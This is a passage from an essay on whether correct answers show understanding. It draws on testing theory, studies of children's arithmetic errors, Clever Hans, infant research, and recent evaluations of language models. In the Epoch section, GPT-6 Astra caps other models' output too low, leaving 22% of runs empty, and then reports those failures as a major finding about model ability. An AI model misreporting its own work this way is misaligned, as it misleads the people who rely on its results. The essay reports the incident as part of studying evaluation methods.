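Leyton-Brown and Shoham write that "no school test can have this many questions". At one sum a minute, a child would need about 167 hours to answer 10,000 sums. A program can answer them in moments and another program can mark them, but many subjects need human markers. At $10 each, marking 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the developers would have to pay again whenever they retrained the system.

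A perfect score on 20 random questions leaves open an error rate of up to about 14%, so a teacher who sets a girl 20 sums and concludes that she understands addition can't be relying on this kind of calculation. If the teacher's confidence is justified, some of it must come from another source, such as the girl's explanations or what the teacher knows about other children.

The choice of distribution also matters a great deal. The program that loses carries gives ridiculous answers to about 0.002% of random ten-digit sums, far below the cap, so by this definition it understands adding ten-digit numbers. It could fail much more often for a shopkeeper whose totals often come to just under a round number. Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the scope as given, and they mention the danger that question writers will leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask. They suspect that a candidate without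 this common knowledge would eventually fail on harder questions too. That may often be true, but the program that can't add 1 to 999,999 gets nearly all the harder-looking sums right.

In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models met their conditions for narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, but not for larger ones. The same arithmetic applies to newer models, and the fewer ridiculous answers a model gives, the more questions an examiner must ask to find one.

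### What an explanation is worth

Teachers make up for the limited number of questions by asking pupils to explain their answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that "an explanation is worth a thousand questions", provided it is an unambiguous procedure, such as an equation or a piece of computer code, that would also answer many other questions. If the examiner can see that the procedure is correct, she can credit the candidate with all the questions it covers and use her remaining questions to test other things.

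In one example, half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half are about literature. Once the candidate states its procedure for multiplying, the examiner needs to sample only the literature questions. Her uncertainty about those counts half as much because they make up half the scope. If she asks 1,000 literature questions and gets no ridiculous answers, her upper limit on the rate of ridiculous answers is 0.3% for literature and 0.15% for the whole scope. She would have needed about 2,000 questions from the whole scope to reach the same limit. For the average score, where uncertainty shrinks more slowly as the questions increase, each literature question is worth about four from the whole scope.

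The saving depends on the examiner assuming that the candidate used the procedure it stated and would apply it reliably to every question covered.

Both assumptions can be false. A child may recite the rule for carrying because her teacher has just repeated it, but add by counting on her fingers. Another may carry correctly while she is explaining, but forget when she is tired. In November 2023, Leyton-Brown and Shoham told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first. The information doesn't settle this, but ChatGPT gave wrong answers with plausible but worthless explanations. The models that defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it are a particular problem for the second assumption.

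An examiner can test the assumptions with further questions, but each one reduces the number of questions that the assumptions save. She can also avoid the assumptions by having the candidate write its procedure as code and running the code on a separate computer. She then knows that this procedure is the one being used and that the computer will apply it reliably. But this tests the candidate together with the computer, which is little help if she wants to know what the candidate can do by itself.

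The first assumption is about how the candidate produced the answer it gave, and the second is about how it would produce others. Neither is about whether an answer is correct. When a teacher accepts a good explanation in place of a thousand sums, she is inferring how the child does sums and relying on that inference.

### Identifying a machine from the outside

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's method can show that mistakes are rare. It is harder to show that there are none, or to work out exactly which machine is being tested. The mathematician Edward F. Moore studied this harder problem in a 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, with machines. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, credit him with the basic framework that engineers still use to test hardware and software as a "black box", where they can see only the inputs and outputs.

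Moore's machines have a finite number of internal *states*. Each input makes the machine produce an output and either change state or stay in the same one. A simple turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push on the bar lets one person through and locks it again.

Suppose an inspector tests whether a turnstile works this way by inserting coins and pushing the bar 1,000 times, and it always responds correctly. The turnstile could still be one that counts its inputs and stays unlocked permanently after the 1,001st. Wittgenstein's pupil similarly went wrong only after 1000. For any finite test, there is a faulty machine that passes it.

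The inspector can avoid this problem only if she knows a limit on the number of states. A turnstile needs about 1,001 states to count to 1,001, so if she knows that this one has only two, a short series of coins and pushes is enough to test it. Lee and Yannakakis describe tests for machines that have a reliable reset button and no more states than their design. The length of the test grows in proportion to pn³, where p is the number of inputs and n the number of states, so doubling the states makes it about eight times as long. Without any limit on the states, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every machine, although experimenters can still identify a great many.

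Knowing a limit isn't always enough in practice, because there can be too many combinations to try. Moore's example was a combination lock, which reveals nothing about its combination until someone enters the whole of it. Yannakakis gives the number of combinations to try as dⁿ⁻¹, for d inputs and n states, so a lock with ten keys and seven states has a million. Real machines have far more states, because each additional bit of memory can double the number, and one kilobyte allows more than 10²⁴⁰⁰.

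Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, say that a tester usually has no sensible way to limit the states of a black box to a small number. They propose that the tester instead list some ordinary sequences of inputs that together reach every state in the design, and assume that a few further inputs are enough to get from there to any state the real machine has. Such a machine can have a very large number of extra states, but they prove that some existing testing methods would still find all its faults.

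A teacher does something similar when she sets ordinary sums and a few awkward ones, and trusts that any mistake a child would make will show up on sums like these. In both cases the tester assumes that no faults occur only far from the normal cases, and the test can't confirm that assumption.

### Assumptions that no test can do without

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's proof doesn't avoid this difficulty. It makes no assumption about how the candidate works internally, but it does assume that the candidate's answer to each question is fixed, whatever came before. That assumption fails for the turnstile that changes after 1,001 inputs and for a pupil who has stopped concentrating by the end of term. Lee and Yannakakis explicitly make the corresponding assumption that the machine doesn't change during the experiment. An examiner who wants to use the result to predict later answers also has to assume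 that the candidate won't change afterwards.

Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. Shieber needed only a limit on how much the universe can store. Pruss (2024) suggests a stricter limit. He says that a machine doesn't think about chess if it plays by looking up the best move in a stored list of about 10⁴⁰ legal positions. To keep such machines out of Turing's test, he would limit a machine to about ten times the memory of a human being. An engineer could check this without understanding how the machine works, but she would have to examine the machine rather than its replies.

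Memory limits can rule out lookup tables, because tables are large, but not a small exception hidden in a sound procedure. A programmer could take a perfect adding program and insert one line that makes it answer 0 whenever the first number is 4,071,936,258. The altered program would need almost no extra memory, and only one in 10 billion random ten-digit sums would reveal the fault. Someone who read the program could find the line in a minute.

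Someone who thinks correct answers are the only usable evidence can reply that all reasoning from samples depends on assumptions, and that nobody faults astronomers for assuming that planets will go on obeying the same laws. The reply is reasonable, and it applies to children as much as to machines, but anyone who makes it accepts that answers are never the whole of the evidence. Two examiners who mark the same paper can reasonably reach different verdicts if they disagree about how much the candidate can store, or about whether the candidate's method is likely to contain odd exceptions. A few thousand more questions may not bring them closer to agreement.

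## How a child's answers can mislead, and what exposes the error

Teachers can't ask each child a few thousand questions, and they rarely rely on scores alone. They watch pupils work, ask them how they got an answer and look at the crossings-out. The IRIS Center's guide *Error Analysis for Mathematics* advises teachers to mark the errors on a page of sums and then work out the type of each one. A child who thinks that 7 + 4 is 13 needs different help from one who misunderstands place value.

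If a school relies on marks and drops these other habits, it can be wrong about a child for years.

### Benny and the answer key

In the early 1970s Stanley Erlwanger, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, visited a sixth-grade class to help pupils who were struggling with mathematics. Benny, a twelve-year-old in the class, didn't seem to need help. The class used a programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which each pupil worked alone through short exercises. An aide marked the work against an answer key, and a pupil who scored at least 80% on a test moved on to the next unit. Benny had used IPI since second grade and was among the fastest in the class. His teacher considered him one of her best pupils and assumed he couldn't have got so far without understanding the earlier work.

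In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) reports asking Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal. Benny wrote 1.2. His rule was to add the top and bottom numbers, which gave 12, and then decide where to put the decimal point. The same rule turned 5/10 into 1.5 and 429/100 into 5.29. It also turned both 4/11 and 11/4 into 1.5, which didn't bother him. To change 0.5 into a fraction, he would accept any two numbers that added to 5, such as 3/2.

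To add decimals, Benny added the digits as whole numbers, then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. He therefore thought 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. He used the same rule to place the decimal point in multiplication, where it works, and correctly said that 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 was 0.024. An examiner who set only multiplication problems would have found nothing wrong.

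Sound rules like this one presumably earned Benny some of his marks. He got others by studying the key. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit it. The key gave only one form of each answer, so if 1/2 was listed, the aide marked 2/4 wrong. Benny rightly saw that this was unfair, but he concluded that his other rejected answers were also right answers in a different form. He thought that 2 + 0.8 was 1.0 and that 2 + 8/10 was 2 8/10, and told Erlwanger that "really they're the same". When Erlwanger suggested that finding answers was like a game, Benny agreed with some emotion and called it "a wild goose chase".

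In these first interviews Erlwanger made up new examples and asked Benny how he decided where to put the decimal point, without teaching him anything or hinting at which answers were correct. Benny's answers followed his rules so consistently that he can't have been guessing. His teacher could have discovered these rules in the same way, but the aide returned Benny's papers directly to him, and he spoke to the teacher only when he wanted a test, a new assignment or some help.

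Erlwanger then gave Benny two lessons a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny now correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as 0.08, so he might well have passed a test on converting fractions like these. He still said that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07, though he said that 3/10 + 4/10 was 0.7. He saw no conflict because the second sum had no decimals in it. But measuring people began to trouble him. He was 157.5 centimetres tall and his friend was 145.5. He knew their combined height was 303 centimetres, but his rule gave 30.30.

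In *The case of the Case of Benny*, Leatham and Winiecke (2014) examined 311 references to the Benny study and found that a quarter used it to show that correct answers don't imply understanding. The study supports a slightly different conclusion, because Benny also gave plenty of wrong answers. The 80% pass mark allowed him to get one question in five wrong, and he could correct others after seeing the answer key. Someone who thinks answers are the only usable evidence can fairly say that the school ignored some of the answers it had. One question about 2/10, asked without an answer key, was enough to show that something was wrong.

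### Finding the rule behind the wrong answers

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton reported that a computer program could find rules like Benny's from a page of sums, without an interview. They called a fault in a pupil's method a "bug", after the kind of fault that lets a program work most of the time but causes the same mistake whenever a particular situation arises. They started with the correct method for subtraction, listed ways a step might go wrong, and worked out what each faulty method would answer.

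Suppose a pupil might have either of two common subtraction bugs. One is to take the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top. The other is to add 10 to the top digit when borrowing but forget to take 1 from the next column.

| Method | 57 − 24 | 143 − 28 | 62 − 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 115 | 18 |
| Takes smaller digit from larger | 33 | 125 | 22 |
| Borrows without reducing the next column | 33 | 125 | 28 |

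The first sum needs no borrowing, so all three methods give the right answer. An answer of 125 to the second sum shows that the pupil has made a mistake, but not which one. In the units column, one faulty method calculates 8 − 3 and the other 13 − 8, and both give 5. The two methods agree whenever the bottom digit is 5 more than the top digit. They give different answers to the third sum, so a teacher who suspected these bugs would choose it over a dozen more like the first.

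Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, describes how Brown and Burton tested a list of nine bugs on the work of 1,325 pupils, who had each done 15 subtractions. On more than 20% of the papers, every answer was exactly what one of the bugs would produce. Another 20% came close. The analysis also revealed new bugs, including a faulty method of borrowing from a zero that 107 pupils used. These pupils got all six of the subtractions that required borrowing from a zero wrong, and their teachers would have seen only a score of 60%. If the test had contained no such subtractions, they would presumably have scored 100%.

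A matching bug is much stronger evidence about a pupil's method than a mark out of 15. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a bug has to predict both which sums a pupil will get wrong and the digits of her wrong answers. They wouldn't accept that a bug existed until it accounted for a whole test. By 1987, researchers had used an improved program on thousands of pupils' papers and found 76 different bugs in subtraction.

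VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, traces one of these bugs to the pupils' textbooks, which introduced borrowing with two-column sums. In those sums, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. A pupil who learns from these examples may not know which column to borrow from in 365 − 109. If she borrows from the tens, she gets the right answer, 256. If she borrows from the hundreds, she gets 166, and if she changes the 5 to 15 without borrowing from either column, she gets 266. VanLehn reproduces a test in which one pupil did all three on different sums. The pupil borrowed from the correct column on two of them, but the mistakes on others suggest that the pupil didn't know which column to use and was coping in several ways.

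That paper also shows that pupils' bugs can change during a test, which makes them difficult to diagnose. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs of this kind couldn't diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Even when one diagnosis fits, others may fit too. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* (Young and O'Shea, 1981) explains many of the errors Brown and Burton had studied with a simpler model, in which pupils leave out a rule or use one that belongs to another kind of sum. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that works out how a pupil has wrongly combined basic skills, without a list of bugs written in advance.

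Brown and VanLehn wanted their theory to produce the bugs that children have and to avoid what they called "star-bugs", faulty methods so absurd that experts agreed no child would ever use them. A keystone set for children depends on knowing which faulty methods children use and which they don't.

### Scores that rise on one test only

Benny studied the answer key by himself. When a school's reputation depends on a published test, its teachers also have an incentive to find out what earns marks on it.

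In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district had switched from one commercial test to another in 1987. Both tests reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the score of an average pupil seven months into third grade. In mathematics, the typical school scored about 4.25 in 1986, the last year of the old test, and 3.7 in the first year of the new one. By 1990 the score had risen to 4.3, so the schools seemed to have recovered.

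In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The typical school's score was 3.83, about four months of schooling below the 1986 score. When they used more recent national averages for the old test, the score fell to 3.7, six months below that year's result on the new test.

Lack of effort seems an unlikely explanation, even though the test didn't count for the pupils. The researchers checked this by giving another group a second version of the district's current test, with different questions of the same kind. This version didn't count either, but in mathematics the median pupil scored at the 78th percentile on both versions. However, practice on the first version could have hidden some of the effect of low effort on the second.

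The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same material in other formats, including questions that pupils had to answer in their own words. They used pupils in two other districts to adjust for the new test's greater difficulty. After this adjustment, pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading than on the district's test.

The pupils' good scores on the second version suggest that they hadn't simply memorised particular questions. Their preparation seems to have suited one type of test, but the public took the scores as a measure of mathematics, which is much broader. A thousand more questions of the same type would have measured the pupils' skill at that type more precisely. The gap between that skill and their wider mathematical ability appeared only when somebody changed the type of question.

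The reading results were less consistent, since the typical school did about as well on the old test in 1990 as on the new one. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article that disputes that high-stakes tests inflate scores, criticizes Koretz and colleagues for naming neither the district nor the tests. They had promised the district confidentiality, which makes their figures hard for others to check.

### Children who can count but can't give you four

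Many two- and three-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" while pointing at a row of toys. If you ask how many there are, they may say "five" without understanding what counting is for, because adults often ask this question and a child can learn to answer it by repeating the last word she said. Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues (2006) report in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* that children sometimes do this even after saying the number words in the wrong order or failing to count each object exactly once.

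In the early 1990s the psychologist Karen Wynn gave children a pile of objects and asked them to hand over a particular number. As Condry and Spelke (2008) describe her results, most children of two and a half gave one object when she asked for one. When she asked for two or three, they gave her a handful, whose size was unrelated to the number she had asked for. Yet these children had just used the same words in counting. For about a year after they memorise a short list of number words, children know the exact meaning of only some of them. A child may reliably hand over one, two or three objects but grab a handful when asked for four.

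Wynn's task could make children seem less able than they are. A child has to remember the number while she picks up the objects and stop at the right moment, so she might fail even if she understands the number word. Le Corre and colleagues therefore gave two-, three- and four-year-olds both demanding tasks and easier ones. With a few exceptions, those who failed the demanding tasks failed the easier ones too.

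In *How Counting Represents Number*, Sarnecka and Carey examined what success on Wynn's task means. They used the task to divide 73 children into those who could hand over only certain numbers of objects and those who could hand over every number requested. They then gave both groups two new tasks about how the list of number words relates to the size of a set. The results supported the idea that only the second group understood how counting represents number.

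Wynn's task is so widely accepted that some researchers use it to define what it measures. Sarnecka and Wright (2013) note that, in much recent work, researchers say children understand numbers when they succeed on the task by using the principle that the last word of a count gives the size of the set. This working definition is convenient, but Le Corre's team and Sarnecka and Carey treated the task as evidence that could be wrong. Otherwise, they would have had no reason to check it.

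### A shortcut that children used before they could explain it

An adult sees at once that 18 + 5 − 5 is 18, but a seven-year-old may add 5 and then subtract it. Both give the same answer, so marking it doesn't reveal which method was used. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) tested whether asking children how they got the answer is enough to find out.

The researchers gave German second-graders problems like this once a week for eight weeks. They timed each answer, then asked the child how she had solved the problem. They classed a problem as calculated if the child took at least eight seconds, appeared to be calculating and said she had calculated. They concluded that she had used the shortcut if she answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said she hadn't. Sometimes a child answered within four seconds with no sign of calculating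 but said she had added and subtracted all the numbers. The researchers took this to mean that she was using the shortcut without being aware of it.

Nearly 90% of the children used the shortcut in this unconscious way before they first reported it. Their average time fell from 12 seconds on the three problems before the change to less than 3 seconds on the problem where it happened (Siegler, 2006, *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*). Most could describe the shortcut within about five more problems, so a lack of words probably wasn't the reason their earlier explanations were wrong.

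This conclusion holds only if children of this age can't do the calculation in four seconds. The sudden drop from 12 seconds makes that plausible, since children rarely speed up that much at arithmetic from one problem to the next. The number of methods is less certain. Siegler and Stern identified five patterns of behaviour, but Siegler and a colleague later built a computer model that produced all five with only two methods, with the shortcut interrupting the calculation at different points.

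Children's use of the shortcut was also a poor guide to how much they understood. The last session included new problems that looked similar, such as 18 + 5 + 5. Children who had practised mostly on problems where the shortcut worked used it more often on the new ones, including those where it gave the wrong answer. A fast, correct answer to 18 + 5 − 5 may therefore mean that a child sees why the fives cancel out, or only that she has noticed the same number twice.

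Siegler and Stern's study counts against the literal claim that correct answers are the only usable evidence of understanding. Their best evidence was how long children took to solve the problems, which isn't an answer, and it gave them good reason to overrule what the children said. A defender can reasonably reply that solution times are still behaviour, since anyone can measure them with a stopwatch, but that reply amounts to the broader claim that all usable evidence is behaviour.

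### When children know more than they show

Researchers can give children too little credit as well as too much. The best-known example is the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who probably underestimated them.

Piaget found that babies younger than about eight months usually didn't search for a toy after watching him cover it with a cloth. He concluded that they didn't yet understand that a hidden object still exists. To find the toy, though, a baby also has to plan how to remove the cloth and then reach for it. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a test, from *competence*, the ability the test is meant to reveal. A baby might understand that the toy is still there but fail the test because she can't coordinate her hands.

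In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman ran a test that required babies only to look. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing up and back like a drawbridge, hiding a box that stood behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes a trick made it seem to swing straight through the space the box occupied. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, as if it surprised them.

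The babies might have just liked watching a screen swing further, so the researchers included a *control condition*, a version of a test in which a suspected shortcut would give a different result from real understanding. If the babies just liked the longer swing, they should also have looked longer at it when there was no box in the screen's path, but they didn't. Other psychologists have suggested other explanations that don't involve understanding hidden objects, and the argument over how much babies know has continued.

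Piaget's *conservation* tasks raised the same problem with older children. He laid out two equal rows of counters, and the child agreed they had the same number. When he spread out one row and asked again, children younger than six or seven often said the longer row had more. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested that some of them were misled by the adult's behaviour. When an adult deliberately changes something and then repeats a question, it is natural to think the adult wants a different answer. McGarrigle and Donaldson had a "naughty teddy" mess up the row by accident instead. Many more children between four and six then said the numbers were still the same.

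That result can mislead in the opposite direction, because a child too distracted by the teddy to think about the counters would also say "the same". The way to tell is to change the actual number of counters, which Chris Moore and Douglas Frye did in 1986. They found that the accidental version helped children when the right answer was "the same" but not when the number had changed. So some of the children who passed McGarrigle and Donaldson's version may not have understood conservation.

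### The horse that could do arithmetic

A horse called Hans became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He could do sums, tell the time, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. People suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was absent. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

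The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, where she argues that people who test AI should learn from research on babies and animals. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle in 1907 by changing the conditions in which Hans answered. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for tiny changes of expression and stopping his tapping when he saw them. Questioners made these changes unintentionally, and Hans could still detect them when Pfungst tried to keep his face still.

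Asking Hans more questions, or questions on more subjects, wouldn't have exposed him. He already did well at arithmetic, cards and music, and this range made him more convincing. Like Jones with his two grandmasters, he got his answers from someone else, so he would have answered random sums correctly too, as long as the person asking could work them out.

### Do babies prefer someone helpful?

Psychologists have since routinely looked for explanations like Pfungst's, though they can take many years to settle a question. In 2007 J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported an experiment in which babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene another shape pushed it to the top, and in the other a different shape pushed it back down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers controlled for some simpler explanations, such as a preference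 for upward movement, and concluded that babies judge individuals by how they treat others.

In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill but never bounced in the other scene, so babies might just like bouncing. Scarf's group made new versions in which the climber bounced at the top after being helped, at the bottom after being pushed down, or both. Babies tended to choose the character from the scene with bouncing, and when both scenes included it they divided about equally. Hamlin replied in 2015 that small differences in Scarf's scenes might have stopped babies from seeing that the climber was trying to get up the hill.

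In 2024, researchers from 37 laboratories published a much larger repeat of the original experiment and found no significant preference for the helper. Hamlin and Scarf had been arguing about why babies chose as they did, but the larger study casts doubt on whether there was a reliable preference to explain. A control condition can reveal that a result has a different cause, but not whether the result would appear again with other babies.

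### What each side can take from these cases

Researchers in these studies changed their judgments about understanding by asking a better question, timing an answer or covering a questioner's face, not by examining a brain. This is good evidence that behaviour is usually enough to judge understanding in practice. It doesn't support the narrower view that only *correct* answers count, since Brown and Burton learned most from wrong answers and Erlwanger from Benny's explanations.

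People who think that how an answer is produced also matters can point out that the investigators nearly always began with a guess about how it was produced. Pfungst had reason to hide the questioner's face only because he suspected that Hans was reading it. His experiment also changed how people interpreted Hans's earlier answers, which were still correct but were no longer evidence that he could add. If only correct answers mattered, learning how Hans produced them should have made no difference.

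The source of such guesses matters most to people who say a test depends on knowing who is taking it. Adults recognize many of the mistakes children make because they also had to learn to count and to borrow in subtraction. It was harder to guess how the horse Hans got his answers. The observers who sent his trainer away had ruled out deliberate cheating, the usual human trick, but they hadn't considered that a horse might be reading the face of anyone who asked him a question.

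## What happens when machines take tests made for people

Researchers now test language models with many of the methods that exposed Benny's rules and the horse Hans. They vary a question slightly, ask the model to explain its answer, and study its mistakes. They have found that marks can overstate or understate a model's ability, and one study found both errors in the same models on the same puzzles.

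### Easy questions, asked again and again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with the same task but small changes to the names, wording or picture.

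Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

This second standard is severe. Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of its six answers leave out the mistake, so it scores 5/15, or a third, for that question. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so a model that got the other three questions right every time would score a third for the whole family, with 23 of its 24 answers correct.

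For each family of questions, four people answered one question without a calculator or any other help, and they were right 91% of the time. The best models did better than that on a single try, even though the questions were chosen because people find them easy.

That is more impressive given how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of a few slightly older models had failed it, and they kept a family only if at least three of the four people had solved its original question. Both rules favour people. They also mean the questions are not a random sample of easy questions, so nobody can use the scores to estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks.

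The 86% can't be compared with a human figure, because nobody asked people the same things 16 times. If people made mistakes at random 9% of the time, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their real figure would probably be higher, since some people are more careful than others and some questions are easier.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail because they use it inconsistently. Their evidence is that these models solved nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. That test is very lenient, since someone guessing at random among ten possible answers would have an 81% chance of passing it. Averaged across the models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which looks more like a missing ability than inconsistent use of one.

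These gaps can be very narrow. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models answered that version wrongly 78 times out of 108, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three versions in total. An examiner who used only one of those three would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### What people and models find hard

If models misunderstand things in the same ways people do, a test that catches every human misunderstanding is sure to work on models too. But Kelly and colleagues found that people and models at least have trouble with different kinds of questions. In the larger pool they selected their questions from, people did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%) and best on pictures (84%). On the selected questions, models scored 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on pictures.

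Logical deduction was the hardest subject for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects in a picture was among the easiest for people and among the hardest for models. People also made some mistakes that examiners usually associate with machines. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

Misreading a picture caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026) established that people can solve its 2,876 questions about pictures, without relying on models' results to do so, and still found consistent weaknesses in models. This suggests that the weakness doesn't appear only because the researchers looked for questions that models fail.

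An earlier test produced a much bigger gap. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual questions, which include counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got nine of the 85 right and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so that score is already out of date.

### Good marks and unacceptable work

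Employers look at exam results because people who do well in exams tend to do better in later work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, checked whether this holds for models by giving them tasks from its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

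In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that staff graded the models' work by the standards they apply to one another. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because they would have rejected every one of these pieces or sent it back for revision.

GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. Psychologists who study babies learn not to mistake a failure caused by the test for a lack of ability.

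*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a second round, in which again no model met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Anyone who had used the index to choose between them would have missed this difference, so the index has limited construct validity as a measure of this kind of work.

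The models may understand the subjects involved even when they fail Epoch's tasks. Some of the tasks depend on taste and on knowing Epoch's house style, and a new graduate who understood statistics well might also have her first chart sent back. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. If testers remove each task that models master, the results will keep showing failure however much the models improve.

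### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

The studies so far compare one set of answers with another. A study of grid puzzles also checked whether models got their right answers for the right reasons.

The puzzles come from a collection called ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that changes the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes. In 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored up to 88% on one set. People had averaged 64% on another, somewhat easier set.

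Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, doubted that such a score shows a grasp of those ideas. They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They compared the results with those of people in an earlier study. Each solver had to state the rule as well as produce the new grid, because different rules can lead to the same grid.

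The correct rule in one puzzle was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated that rule, much as a person did. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples but has nothing to do with top and bottom, and it gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, put their code numbers in order and take the second. This rule also fits the examples and happened to give the right answer, so an examiner who marked only the grid would have given Claude full credit.

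Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and incorrect rules. Most published tests on these puzzles present each grid to the model as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. The researchers tried both this format and pictures. People saw only pictures and got 73% of the grids right, while o3 got 77% when given digits.

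The next table shows the results when the models could also write and run Python code. The rule figures for text combine the results that Beger and colleagues report separately for right and wrong grids.

| Model and format | Correct grid | Stated the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% |
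| Gemini, pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude, pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the tasks were presented as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, by about 18 and 14 percentage points respectively. When they were presented as pictures, accuracy understated this for all three models. Gemini, for example, produced the right grid for only 6% of the picture tasks but stated the intended rule four times as often.

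Claude's two figures for text are nearly equal because two kinds of error cancel out. About 19% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but it also stated the intended rule for many grids it got wrong. Some of those errors were only in formatting, such as commas between the rows. When the researchers accepted grids that were correct apart from their format, Claude's score in text without Python rose from 60% to 73%.

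Most of the models' trouble with pictures seems to have come from misperceiving them. The models misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, and such errors affected about half of o3's attempts and three-quarters of Gemini's. These errors may hide ability, as poor coordination may have hidden infants' ability in Piaget's test with the hidden toy. They should count heavily against a claim that a model understands pictures, but only slightly against a claim that it can reason about "above" and "below".

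### How strong is the comparison with people?

About 27% of the correct grids that o3 and Gemini produced in text came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. But people stated a clear, intended rule for 74% of their correct grids, about the same as o3's 73%. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules for the other 19% of people's correct grids, because they were missing or unclear. The size of the difference therefore depends on what rules people had in mind for those grids.

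Beger and colleagues have some further evidence that people thought differently from the models. People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. One would expect this difference if people looked for objects and the models looked for patterns in the digits.

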